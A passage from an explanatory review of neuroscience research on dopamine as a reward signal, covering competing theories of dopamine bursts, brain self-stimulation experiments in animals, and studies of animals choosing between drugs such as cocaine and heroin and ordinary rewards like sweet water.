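Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the burst had its effect by making the sugar water more attractive. They gave rats two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally, grape and tropical punch, and stimulated the dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the burst could teach a rat that a light meant sugar without making the sugar more attractive.

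On the standard account, such a burst raises the value estimate of whatever came before it, which is model-free learning. It might instead strengthen a link between two events, so that the rat expects the second when it meets the first. That would be model-based learning, and a cue could gain such a link without becoming attractive. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (Sharpe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reported evidence for such links but did not measure value separately.

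Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, did. In their first experiment, 16 rats met a series of sounds and lights that had nothing to do with food. One cue, A, was always followed by a sound, X. The experimenters then added a second cue, C, alongside A. Because A already predicted X, the rats would normally have learned little about C. In half of the rats, a one-second burst at the start of X made up for this. X was later paired with sugar pellets, and the experimenters tested C in two ways:

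- When C sounded, the stimulated rats went to the food port more than they did for a comparison cue. They had apparently learned that C led to X, and X to food.
- When pressing a lever produced C, they pressed no more than for the comparison cue. They did press for X, which had directly preceded food.

A second experiment tested the two accounts against each other. When rats hear two cues paired 48 times instead of the usual 12, and the second cue is later paired with food, they are less likely to go to the food port when they hear the first. Psychologists think the rats come to treat the second cue as a different event when it follows the first. Stimulation reduced visits to the food port, as expected if bursts speed up this kind of learning. If bursts added value, stimulation should have increased visits.

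In the third experiment, a light preceded a burst 280 times, and the rats still worked no harder for the light than unstimulated rats did. This is some evidence against the idea that rats want the bursts, because an animal that wants something usually comes to value cues that predict it. Yet Sharpe and colleagues found that rats would press a lever to stimulate these same neurons.

The evidence that stimulation added no value is weaker than the evidence that it affected learning, because the groups were small, with only six stimulated rats in the third experiment. Other experiments have found that stimulation does add value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a monkey that chose between two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by the same juice plus stimulation of its dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, it came to prefer the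 second picture. Sharpe and colleagues accept that a rat can come to work for a cue that has been paired with stimulation many times, with no outside event to explain the burst. They suggest that the effect of a burst depends on how long it lasts and what else is happening. Value may build up when, for example, a lever delivers stimulation and nothing else.

More recent recordings also suggest that the bursts signal more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned which neutral cue followed which. Release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues, and later their errors in predicting reward. If this is right, a learner that wanted the bursts would seem more curious than greedy, because it would seek surprises in general, including ones that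 aren't pleasant.

### Three rival accounts

Some researchers think the bursts are not reward prediction errors. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues propose that when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal looks back through its memory for what came before it. In their account, dopamine marks an event as one whose cause is worth learning.

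The two accounts differ in which proportion the animal tracks. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and each is followed by a drop of sugar water. Looking forward, 100% of tones lead to sugar, and looking back, 100% of sugar deliveries follow a tone. If 100 more tones come without sugar, the forward figure falls to 50% and the backward figure stays at 100%. If instead 100 more drops of sugar come without a tone, the backward figure falls to 50% and the forward figure stays at 100%. The backward account also corrects for how often the tone occurs anyway, because a tone that sounded constantly would precede every reward by chance.

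Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum closely tied to reward. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew over repeated drops in every mouse, although the animals had licked eagerly from the first drop. On the prediction-error account, the response should have been largest for the first drops and then shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, but on the same account it should be larger after a short wait, because the drop comes sooner than expected.

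Other tests used a tone that came before the sugar. When the sugar stopped coming, the mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone kept triggering dopamine release long afterwards. When the experimenters kept giving sugar after the tone but added extra drops at other times, the dopamine response to the tone faded faster. One would expect this pattern from the backward figures.

This counts against some versions of the prediction-error theory more than others. In the test with extra drops, for example, the theory predicts an unchanged response only if the learner ignores the time between trials. If it also learns that sugar is common in the chamber, the tone adds less information and the response should fall.

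Qian and colleagues tried to distinguish the accounts by comparing extra rewards that had their own cue with extra rewards that had none. Neither kind follows the original cue, so on a simple backward account both should weaken the response to that cue equally. The uncued rewards weakened it more, which Qian and colleagues took as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may treat different cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, so a reward after any cue helps preserve what they learned about the original one. This would explain the result, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

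The speed of learning also gives the backward account some support. According to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice learn more from each pairing when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap. A mouse that gets 6 pairings in an hour should therefore learn about as much as one that gets 60. But with a fixed learning rate of 0.05, the update rule would bring the cue's value to about 26% of its final level after 6 pairings and 95% after 60. The rule could fit the finding if its learning rate depended on the gap, but the simple version gives no reason why it should.

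In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine acts as the learning rate α. The standard view is that it acts as an error term, like (r − b) in the REINFORCE update.

In the earlier lever example, suppose the learner presses with a probability of 0.5, the baseline is 0.5, α is 0.5, and a press brings no reward. Without an artificial burst, θ falls by 0.125. If a burst doubles α, θ falls by 0.25 and the learner presses even less. If the burst instead adds 1 to the error, θ rises by 0.125 and the learner presses more.

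Coddington and colleagues trained nine thirsty mice with a tone that came shortly before sweetened water. The water arrived whatever the mice did, but over some 800 trials they got faster at collecting it. In the computer model that fitted the mice best, the error was the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how well it was expected to do, and dopamine set the size of the adjustment (the learning rate). A version in which dopamine signaled the error itself learned less well. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were also the slowest to collect it at the end (a correlation of 0.81), which is surprising if larger responses simply produce better learning. Nine animals are few for a correlation, but artificial dopamine bursts of about natural size also had several effects that were consistent with dopamine setting a learning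 rate and not with value learning.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) proposes that dopamine can signal an error in predicting the animal's own movements. Mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, responded more strongly to the chosen movement when the mouse was less likely to make that movement after that sound. If a mouse goes left with a probability of 0.5, going left produces an error of 0.5. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the error is 0.1. The signal strengthens whatever the animal just did in that situation, whether or not it was rewarded, and so builds habits.

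Action prediction errors couldn't teach an animal which side is rewarded, because they would strengthen a wrong choice as readily as a right one. Greenstreet and colleagues think that reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum first lead the mouse to the right choice, and that action prediction errors then make that choice stable. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and dopamine may carry different signals to different parts of the striatum.

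### "Wanting" and "liking"

All these accounts are about learning, in which a burst now changes what the animal does later. Berridge and Robinson hold that dopamine has a more immediate role, which is to produce "wanting", and that "liking" depends mostly on other systems.

Their main evidence comes from how rats react to tastes. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its lips, and one that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies react in similar ways. Experimenters can drip a solution straight into a rat's mouth and film its reaction, so they can measure "liking" even in a rat that won't work for food or walk over to it.

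Berridge, Robinson and their colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved with food available if the experimenters hadn't fed them by tube. Sugar on the tongue still produced the usual licking, and bitter quinine the usual gaping. The rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had been followed by illness. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but didn't show more "liking" when they tasted it. Drugs that act on opioid receptors in small areas of the nucleus accumbens do increase the "liking" reactions.

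Rats can still make these reactions when the brainstem has been cut off from the rest of the brain, so the reactions may be mere reflexes. But in an intact rat they change with hunger and learned aversions, so they carry some information about how good the food is to the animal at that moment. It is harder to say whether they show conscious pleasure. The experiments are better evidence that a rat can react normally to sweetness without dopamine than that it enjoys the sweetness as before.

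The flavour test by Steinberg and colleagues is consistent with this account, because extra dopamine during drinking didn't make the drink more attractive. The results on cues are harder to reconcile with it. Steinberg and colleagues mention a study in which dopamine was necessary for a cue to become attractive, but not for an animal to learn what the cue predicted. Sharpe and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The dopamine bursts they induced taught rats what a cue predicted without making the cue attractive. Perhaps the two experiments engaged different kinds of learning, but nobody can yet say in general when a burst will make a cue attractive.

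### Which of these could an animal want?

The brain therefore contains several candidates for "the reward signal", and an animal that wanted one of them need not want the others.

| Candidate | What an animal that wanted it would seek |
|---|---|
| Reward itself (r) | Good outcomes, however familiar |
| Reward prediction error | Outcomes better than it expected |
| Prediction error of any kind | Surprises, pleasant or not |
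| Marker of events with causes worth learning | Important events, familiar or not |
| Learning rate | Moments that change its behaviour a lot, in either direction |
| Action prediction error | Actions it rarely takes in that situation |
| "Liking" | Pleasure, whether or not it learns anything |

The table does not include "wanting" because wanting is a pull towards something else, and an animal can feel that pull without trying to feel more of it.

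A reward signal, as defined here, must strengthen or weaken what the learner just did. The dopamine burst to the nucleus accumbens is the best-supported candidate, because experimenters have changed what rats learned by producing it artificially, although they still disagree about what it represents. A learning rate meets the definition only in part, because it affects the size of a change but not its direction. "Liking" would meet it only if pleasure itself strengthened behaviour, and the facial reactions can't show whether it does.

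The raw reward r is harder to locate. In the 1997 model, dopamine neurons receive a measure of reward from other cells and compare it with what the animal expected. Taste, hunger and thirst must all contribute to that measure, but no recording described here identifies a single group of cells that carries it.

This affects how to interpret an experiment in which a rat presses a lever to stimulate its dopamine neurons. The stimulation produces the output of the comparison without the reward that is normally one of its inputs. If the output is a prediction error, each press signals a better-than-expected reward that the rat never received. If it is a learning rate, each press mainly increases how much the rat learns from what just happened, and it is less clear why the rat would keep pressing. If Berridge and Robinson are right, the rat may feel strongly drawn to the lever but get little pleasure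 from pressing it. In that case, an experimenter who wanted to know whether rats pursue pleasure would do better to stimulate the areas that increase "liking".

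## Self-stimulation experiments in animals

Experimenters have let animals control electrodes in their own brains since the early 1950s, and the first case was partly an accident. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was exploring the area of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to his account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, researchers at Yale had just found an area where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it. Olds wanted to know whether other areas had the opposite effect. He put a rat in an open enclosure and pressed a handheld button to give it a quarter of a second of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept returning to where it had last received the current. Olds could steer it from corner to corner by choosing when to press.

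Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, moved the test to a box with a large lever. Pressing the lever sent current through the electrode and did nothing else. For part of the experiment they switched the current off, so each of the 15 rats served as its own control. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, spent 75 to 92% of their time pressing while the current was on, and 6 to 21% while it was off.

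In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. In one of them, stimulation affected behaviour at 47 of 76 sites in the rat brain. Rats came back for more at 36 of these and avoided it at the other 11. Olds measured how strongly they came back by counting presses on a pedal that delivered at most half a second of current each time. A rat stepped on the pedal whenever it looked out of the box's only opening, so even without current it pressed about 25 times in the first hour, then five times an hour or less. With current, the rate depended heavily on where the electrode was.

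| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | Up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |

The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, helps regulate hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour. With an electrode at one of the best sites, a rat began searching the box right after its first shock and was pressing steadily within a minute or two.

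### Food, foot shocks and starvation

Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment compared rats' lever pressing with and without current, and didn't make the rats choose between stimulation and food. Popular accounts often say the rats pressed until they died, but the deaths come from later drug research, in which animals with unlimited access to intravenous cocaine or similar stimulants lost a great deal of weight and sometimes died.

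The claim that rats will starve for brain stimulation has better support from experiments such as the one in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). When hungry rats had only a limited time each day to press a lever for either food or stimulation, they gave up food to the point of starvation.

The short daily session matters a lot here because it was the rat's only chance to eat. Every minute spent at the stimulation lever left less time for food, and most of the resulting hunger came later, when the rat could not eat. A rat that gave little weight to the next day could therefore starve without preferring stimulation to staying alive. Valenstein and Beer had already reported in 1964 that rats with stimulation available around the clock kept eating. With constant access, a rat can press for hours and still stop for a meal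 when it gets hungry enough.

The starving rats' choice also doesn't establish that they were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Food triggers the reward signal too, so the rats were choosing between a strong signal without food and a presumably weaker signal with food. Their choice is consistent with wanting only the signal, but also with wanting both the signal and food and finding the stimulation much stronger.

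Experimenters have also measured how much pain animals will endure for stimulation. Olds describes a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. After three stimulations at one lever, a rat had to cross the grid to get three more at the other, and the shock to its feet increased until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without it. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

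Early experiments used electrodes, which excited every kind of cell near the tip, but later ones used light to activate dopamine neurons alone. Pascoli and colleagues reported in 2015 that some mice kept working for this stimulation when it also brought foot shocks, while others gave up. In 2023, Jovanoski and colleagues reported that hungry fruit flies would endure electric shocks to reach an odour that had earlier accompanied the activation of certain dopamine neurons. This suggests that cues that predict the stimulation can also motivate animals.

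### Differences from working for food

Animals often stop pressing a lever almost at once when it no longer delivers brain stimulation, whereas they usually give up gradually when it no longer delivers food. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press a lever that triggered five seconds of light stimulation to dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain. When the experimenters turned the stimulation off, six mice immediately pressed less, and when they turned it back on, pressing returned to its earlier rate.

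Animals can also be slow to begin pressing at the start of a session. A few free bursts of stimulation (*priming*) quickly get them pressing again. One interpretation is that each burst creates a short-lived urge for another, whereas hunger gives a rat a reason to press for food before it has tasted any. If so, self-stimulation would seem more like scratching an itch than pursuing a goal.

One of Olds's results counts against the strongest version of this idea. Rats ran through a maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains, with no free stimulation beforehand. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. Any urge left by the previous day's stimulation had had many hours to fade, so the rats must have remembered where the stimulation was and still been willing to run for it.

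Some of the differences may come from how experimenters deliver stimulation. A rat that presses for current feels the result immediately, while a rat that presses for food has to walk to a tray and eat. Psychologists used to think that rats would work for stimulation only if they got it after very few presses. In 1965, Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins set up a lever that made a second lever slide into the box, and each press on the second lever delivered stimulation. Rats would press the first lever 200 times to get access to the second, which is comparable to how they work for ordinary rewards.

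Rats eventually become sated with food, but whether they become sated with brain stimulation depends on where the electrode is. Olds reports that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down considerably when they had access all day. One rat with a septal electrode, the site famous from the 1954 experiment, pressed 1,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a full 24 hours.

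*A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* makes practical use of the lack of satiety at other sites. Tedford, Holtz and colleagues (2014) explain that food loses value during a session as rats fill up, while stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of fibres running through the hypothalamus, keeps its value, so they used it as the reward in gambling experiments. Rats chose between a lever that reliably delivered weak stimulation and one that delivered strong stimulation only some of the time. They chose the strong stimulation less often as it became less likely, and they also weighed it against delay and effort, so they weren't simply unable to resist it.

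Animals do not always take as much stimulation as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same burst, but one slightly raised the current for the next burst and the other lowered it. Over sessions of 240 and 360 minutes, two rats kept the current within a fairly narrow range by occasionally switching levers. A rat that wanted the strongest possible signal should have stayed at the lever that raised the current. But a stronger current spreads further from the electrode. Olds found places in the hypothalamus where raising the current reduced pressing for a while, apparently because it had reached neighbouring cells that produce avoidance. The two rats may have been seeking the largest reward they could get without an unpleasant effect.

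Light stimulation avoids most of that problem because it affects only the chosen cells, but Rossi and colleagues found limits there too. When four mice had to press three or five times for each burst instead of once, they pressed more and got about the same number of bursts. When the required number of presses rose by five after every burst, mice soon pressed less.

In another test, the stimulation lasted as long as a mouse held the lever down, and the four mice's presses became shorter. Rossi and colleagues took this as evidence against immediate pleasure, because mice that enjoyed the stimulation from moment to moment should have learned to hold on. They couldn't exclude a delayed pleasure or one that came when the stimulation ended. The stimulation might also be rewarding when it starts and unpleasant as it continues, a possibility that experimenters had investigated with electrodes in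 the 1950s. A mouse that wanted prediction errors could also shorten its presses if a long burst soon stopped being a surprise, but they didn't test this.

### Measuring strength against cost

Pressing rate depends on more than how rewarding the stimulation is. A rat may press slowly because the stimulation is weak, pressing is tiring, the current makes it twitch, or it would rather groom. Peter Shizgal's group at Concordia University in Montreal tries to separate some of these causes by independently varying the strength of the stimulation and the work required to get it.

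*Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which a rat has to hold down a lever for a set time to earn a burst of stimulation. While holding the lever, the rat can't rest, groom or explore. The experimenters record the share of the available time that the rat spends working, and the paper describes the result as a "reward mountain". When the stimulation is strong and the required time is short, the rat works almost all the time, which forms a plateau. The mountain slopes down as the stimulation gets weaker or the required time gets longer.

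Leaving out the effort of pressing and the small amount of lever-holding that happens for no reward, we can write the model behind this as

share of time working = (R/P)^a / ((R/P)^a + E^a)

where R is the intensity of the reward, P is its price in seconds, E is the payoff from everything else the rat could do, and a is how sensitive the rat is to price. Suppose R = 10 and both E and a are 1. At a price of 5 seconds, working pays 10/5 = 2, and the rat works 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, of the time. At 10 seconds it works half the time, and at 40 seconds 20%. The price at which a rat works half the time therefore shows how much the stimulation is worth to it.

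Reward intensity R doesn't rise in proportion to the stimulation. What matters on the input side is the total firing that the stimulation causes, so fewer cells firing faster can have the same effect as more cells firing slowly. As this total increases, R climbs steeply and then levels off, even though the cells could still fire faster. A typical curve of this kind is

R = K f^g / (f^g + F^g)

where f is the number of pulses per second, K is the highest possible intensity, F is the pulse rate that produces half of it, and g sets the steepness.

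A drug could make stimulation more attractive in two ways. It could make the system more sensitive to its input, so that fewer pulses are needed, which lowers F. Or it could amplify the output, which raises K. With K = 10, F = 50 and g = 4, the two effects look like this:

| | R at 50 pulses per second | R at 200 pulses per second |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 5 | 10 |
| Drug halves F | 9.4 | 10 |
| Drug doubles K | 10 | 20 |

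The drugs' effects would look almost the same if only the weaker stimulation were tested. At the higher rate, halving F changes almost nothing because the curve is already flat, but doubling K doubles the work the rat will do for each reward. Older methods couldn't distinguish these cases because they varied either the strength of the stimulation or the work required, but not both. The reward mountain model can't distinguish doubling K from halving all the work requirements.

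### Dopamine as one route among several

For about forty years, most researchers believed that electrical self-stimulation works through dopamine neurons. Drugs that boost dopamine let rats respond to weaker currents, and drugs that block it have the opposite effect. Yet the axons of dopamine neurons are very thin and lack an insulating sheath, so only a strong current makes them fire, and rats work hard for currents too weak to excite many of these axons. Researchers usually explained this with a series circuit, in which the current excites faster, insulated fibres that in turn excite the dopamine neurons, which produce the reward.

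Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues tested this with a drug that slows the removal of released dopamine. In earlier experiments, rats worked for electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, and the drug shifted the mountain only along the price axis, as if it had doubled K. In the new experiment, rats worked for light that activated dopamine neurons directly, and the drug shifted the mountain along both axes, so it also changed how much stimulation the rats needed.

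The series circuit is hard to reconcile with both results. Boosting dopamine did not change the rats' sensitivity to electrical stimulation, but it should have done so too if the electrical signal had to pass through the dopamine neurons and the effect of their output then levelled off as it grew. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues propose that the dopamine neurons and the insulated fibres are parallel routes that meet further along, where the brain evaluates rewards and decides whether to pursue them.

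This evidence is indirect because it depends on the shape of the curve and compares two separate experiments. It also doesn't rule out a role for dopamine in electrical self-stimulation, because the drug still made rats willing to work harder for the stimulation. Dopamine may affect how hard the work seems. Panagis, Vlachou and colleagues (2022), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Reward*, describe an experiment in which the dopamine blocker pimozide interfered with rats' response to effort but had no apparent effect when the stimulation served only as a cue for which lever to choose.

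If the proposal is right, a rat pressing thousands of times an hour for electrical stimulation may be pursuing something other than a dopamine burst. In earlier work by Shizgal's group, rats offered stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle or sugar water on the tongue chose whichever was worth more to them, and they valued the two together more than either alone. The brain apparently puts both on a common scale, which makes the stimulation look more like the raw reward r than like a prediction error, though these results don't show which cells carry r.

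### Natural and unnatural bursts

Sharpe and colleagues found that rats would press a lever for bursts of light stimulation to their dopamine neurons, even though these bursts didn't make cues attractive. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the rate of stimulation explained this mismatch. Dopamine neurons that signal a prediction error typically fire 10 to 20 times a second (10 to 20 Hz), but self-stimulation experiments often use 50 Hz or more.

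Eleven rats first heard two sounds, a clicker and white noise. One sound was paired with sugar pellets and the other with stimulation of the rat's dopamine neurons, given in one-second bursts at 20 Hz for six rats and 50 Hz for five. As training went on, the rats moved around more during both sounds, but they went to the food port only for the sound paired with pellets.

The rats then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. Every press was rewarded for the first two days, but the chance of a reward fell to one in five for the next three days and one in ten for the last three. Rats stimulated at 20 Hz pressed for stimulation while every press was rewarded, but didn't keep it up when rewards became less likely, although they continued to work for food. Rats stimulated at 50 Hz worked about as hard for stimulation as for food throughout.

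The last stage was a transfer test, which examines what an animal expects when it hears a cue. The experimenters played the sounds while both levers were available but delivered nothing. If a sound makes a rat think of pellets in particular, the rat should press the pellet lever more, even though it never heard the sound while learning to press. If the sound is just exciting or generally valuable, the rat should press both levers more.

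| | Sound for pellets | Sound for stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz (6 rats) | More presses on the pellet lever | No increase on either lever |
| 50 Hz (5 rats) | More presses on the pellet lever | More presses on the stimulation lever |

The rats, then, treated stimulation at 50 Hz, but not at 20 Hz, as a particular reward that a sound could bring to mind, much as they treated sugar. The sound for stimulation didn't make the rats press both levers more at either rate. One would expect that increase if a dopamine burst simply gave value to whatever came before it.

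The groups are very small, and Millard and colleagues analysed them separately in the transfer test. The direct evidence of a difference between the two stimulation rates therefore comes from the lever training, where the difference was large. They repeated the 20 Hz result in new rats that could each earn only stimulation or only food, so it is unlikely that the stimulation had seemed poor only in comparison with sugar.

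Millard and colleagues also tested whether the 20 Hz bursts had any effect at all, by giving nine other rats the blocking procedure that Steinberg and colleagues had used. A 20 Hz burst when the food arrived made the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. They responded less to the cue after the experimenters paired that food with a drug that causes nausea, so they had learned which food the cue predicted. The same rats later pressed a lever for 50 Hz stimulation. Those that had learned more from the 20 Hz bursts tended to press more (a correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that both rates acted on the same kind of cell.

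Recordings from seven neurons showed that the two rates produced about the same number of spikes, because the cells couldn't sustain firing at 50 Hz for a whole second. With the faster light, more of the spikes came at the beginning of the burst. In three other rats, the faster light also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

The recordings also complicate the description of 50 Hz as unnatural. A food pellet triggered the release of significantly more dopamine than the 20 Hz burst did, and for longer, and the peak after food was not measurably different from the peak at 50 Hz. So although 50 Hz is well above the normal firing rate of these neurons, it may release a similar amount of dopamine to food. With three rats, though, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

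### What the animals were pressing for

Rossi and colleagues have the best evidence against the idea that animals press a lever for stimulation because they have come to want the lever itself. This could happen because dopamine can make cues attractive, and the lever is the most obvious cue in the box. But when they swapped the working lever with the one that did nothing, three mice switched to the lever that now worked. In a stricter test, stimulation came automatically every ten seconds as long as the mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed it by 15 seconds. An animal drawn to the lever itself would have kept pressing. All four mice soon pressed less, although their pressing declined more slowly than when stimulation stopped altogether. Also, the first rat at McGill had no lever, and the rats in the maze had to run to one they couldn't see at the start.

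Novelty alone doesn't explain why rats cross a painful grid for stimulation or press at the same rate for months, though the animals might also be after an unusual sensation. A new sensory event can be mildly rewarding in itself, and rats will press a bar just to turn on a light. Rossi and colleagues controlled for the light in the brain with mice that lacked the light-sensitive channel, and those mice didn't learn to press. This control doesn't rule out a sensation produced by the firing neurons. Millard and colleagues conclude that stimulation at 50 Hz creates a sensory event that acts as a specific reward. The rats therefore recognized the stimulation as something in particular, but they recognized sugar in the same way, and that is no reason to think they want sugar only for its novelty. The sugar-water comparison is also hard to explain unless the stimulation had value for the rat.

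A more serious alternative is that some electrodes give the rat a false impression of an ordinary outcome. Olds found sites where rats pressed faster when they were hungry, and others where they pressed faster when they had more testosterone. One castrated rat responded to a weak current after testosterone injections, but without them it ignored a current more than three times as strong. Testosterone tended to reduce pressing at the sites where hunger increased it. A rat with an electrode at a hunger site might be pressing for something like the experience of eating. It would still get the signal without the food, but it wouldn't need to value the signal itself, just as a person can enjoy saccharin without valuing the nerve impulses from the tongue.

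Of these findings, the 20 Hz result is the most relevant to an animal's ordinary reward signal, because those bursts resemble the signal that food normally triggers and the rats learned about cues from them. If rats pressed ten times for a pellet only to get the burst that comes with it, they should have pressed about as hard for the burst alone. They didn't, so they seem to get something more from food. That could be the larger and longer release of dopamine that Millard and colleagues measured after food, which the 20 Hz burst did not reproduce. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that rats work for the firing of dopamine neurons at its natural rate, but they may still work for the dopamine that reaches the nucleus accumbens.

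The 20 Hz burst may also have been a weak reward rather than no reward. The same rats poked their noses into a hole very often for it when every poke delivered a burst, and they lost interest only when each burst required more pokes. Shizgal's mountain model predicts this pattern for any reward of modest strength. Testing whether 20 and 50 Hz differ in kind would require measuring frequencies in between, at several work requirements, to see whether the rats' willingness to work rises smoothly or jumps.

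There is good evidence that animals pursue strong stimulation once they have felt it. They learn new actions to get it, remember overnight where to get it, work hard and endure pain for it, and under some conditions choose it over food they need. But all of them had felt it before they worked for it. Olds's rats first pressed the pedal by accident while looking out of the box, and Tedford's rats had long training before they made any choices.

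## Animals choosing between drugs and other rewards

A rat with a tube in a vein can press a lever to inject itself with cocaine, much as Olds's rats pressed a pedal for current. The drug reaches the brain within seconds, without the rat tasting or swallowing it, and makes dopamine build up in the striatum. The rat therefore has something close to direct access to its reward signal. Experimenters can also offer the drug alongside an ordinary reward, such as food or company, and see which the animal chooses.

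The approximation is rough because drugs also act elsewhere. Cocaine suppresses appetite, and Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) point out in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* that it also activates stress pathways in the brain. Heroin increases appetite, and morphine quiets the distress cries of isolated animals. Heroin also seems to depend less on dopamine: high doses of a dopamine blocker stopped rats from working for cocaine but only slightly reduced how much heroin they took. A drug that the animal drinks also has a taste. The lights and levers that go with a drug become attractive in themselves, and after regular opioid use an animal may take the next dose mainly to relieve withdrawal.

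### Unlimited access

In 1978, Aigner and Balster let rhesus monkeys choose between an injection of cocaine and 5 grams of food every 15 minutes, day and night. The monkeys got no other food. They chose cocaine almost every time. Oxford University Press' *Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?* reports that they lost up to 10% of their body weight in eight days. Aigner and Balster then ended the experiment out of concern for the animals' health.

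This result is stronger than the starvation of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, which could eat only during a short daily session. A monkey with up to 96 choices a day could have eaten a good meal and still taken dozens of doses. But the cocaine would also have dulled the monkey's hunger, so it may not have badly wanted the food it gave up.

Bozarth and Wise gave 23 rats continuous access to either cocaine or heroin for a month. According to *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a 1985 NZPA-Reuter newspaper report, 90% of the cocaine group and 36% of the heroin group died. The cocaine rats stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their weight, while the heroin rats kept grooming and maintained their weight.

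The deaths are a poor measure of how much the rats wanted cocaine, because cocaine is poisonous in large amounts. In another experiment, some rats passively received the same infusions that a littermate earned by pressing a lever. When sessions ran to 80 infusions, more of the passive rats died than the lever-pressing rats did.

The animals in these experiments also had little else to do. A rat on a permanent infusion line more or less has to live alone, because the lines tangle and cagemates gnaw on them (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989, *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*).

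### Rat Park

The psychologist Bruce Alexander suspected that laboratory rats took drugs because they were isolated. In the late 1970s, he and his colleagues kept 16 to 22 rats together in an 8.8-square-metre enclosure, known as Rat Park, and others alone in standard cages. Both groups could drink a sweetened morphine solution. The isolated rats drank a lot of it, while the grouped rats drank very little.

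A dominant rat might have kept the others away from the morphine, and some researchers doubt that drinking is a good measure of a drug's appeal. Bozarth and colleagues therefore let rats take heroin intravenously for two hours a day. In the first week, 63% of the isolated rats and 35% of the grouped rats took more heroin than rats normally take of plain salt water. By the fifth week, 91% of the isolated rats and 82% of the grouped rats did, and the two groups took similar amounts. With cocaine, housing made no significant difference at any stage.

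This study differed from Rat Park in that the grouped rats lived ten to a cage of less than half a square metre, and each took the drug alone. Petrie followed Rat Park more closely in 1996 by measuring how much morphine rats drank, and concluded that housing was not the most important influence. Company may slow the uptake of opioids, but the evidence that it prevents uptake is weak.

### Sweet water or cocaine

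Unlike Rat Park, which changed where rats lived, an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues made rats give up one reward to get another. The rats lived in groups of two or three, with free access to food and water. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, a rat tried each lever twice with the other unavailable, then chose between them eight times, ten minutes apart.

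Of all the rats that chose between cocaine and sweet water, 94% preferred the sweet water. The 43 rats that had both rewards from the start reliably preferred sweet water by the second day, and chose cocaine only about 16% of the time. They had learned what the cocaine lever did, since they pressed it on nearly every trial when it was the only option. Rats also preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst didn't explain their preference for sweet water.

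Lenoir and colleagues then tried to make cocaine win.

| Change | Rats | Effect on preference for sweet water |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine dose raised to 1.5 mg, half the dose that causes convulsions | 11 | None |
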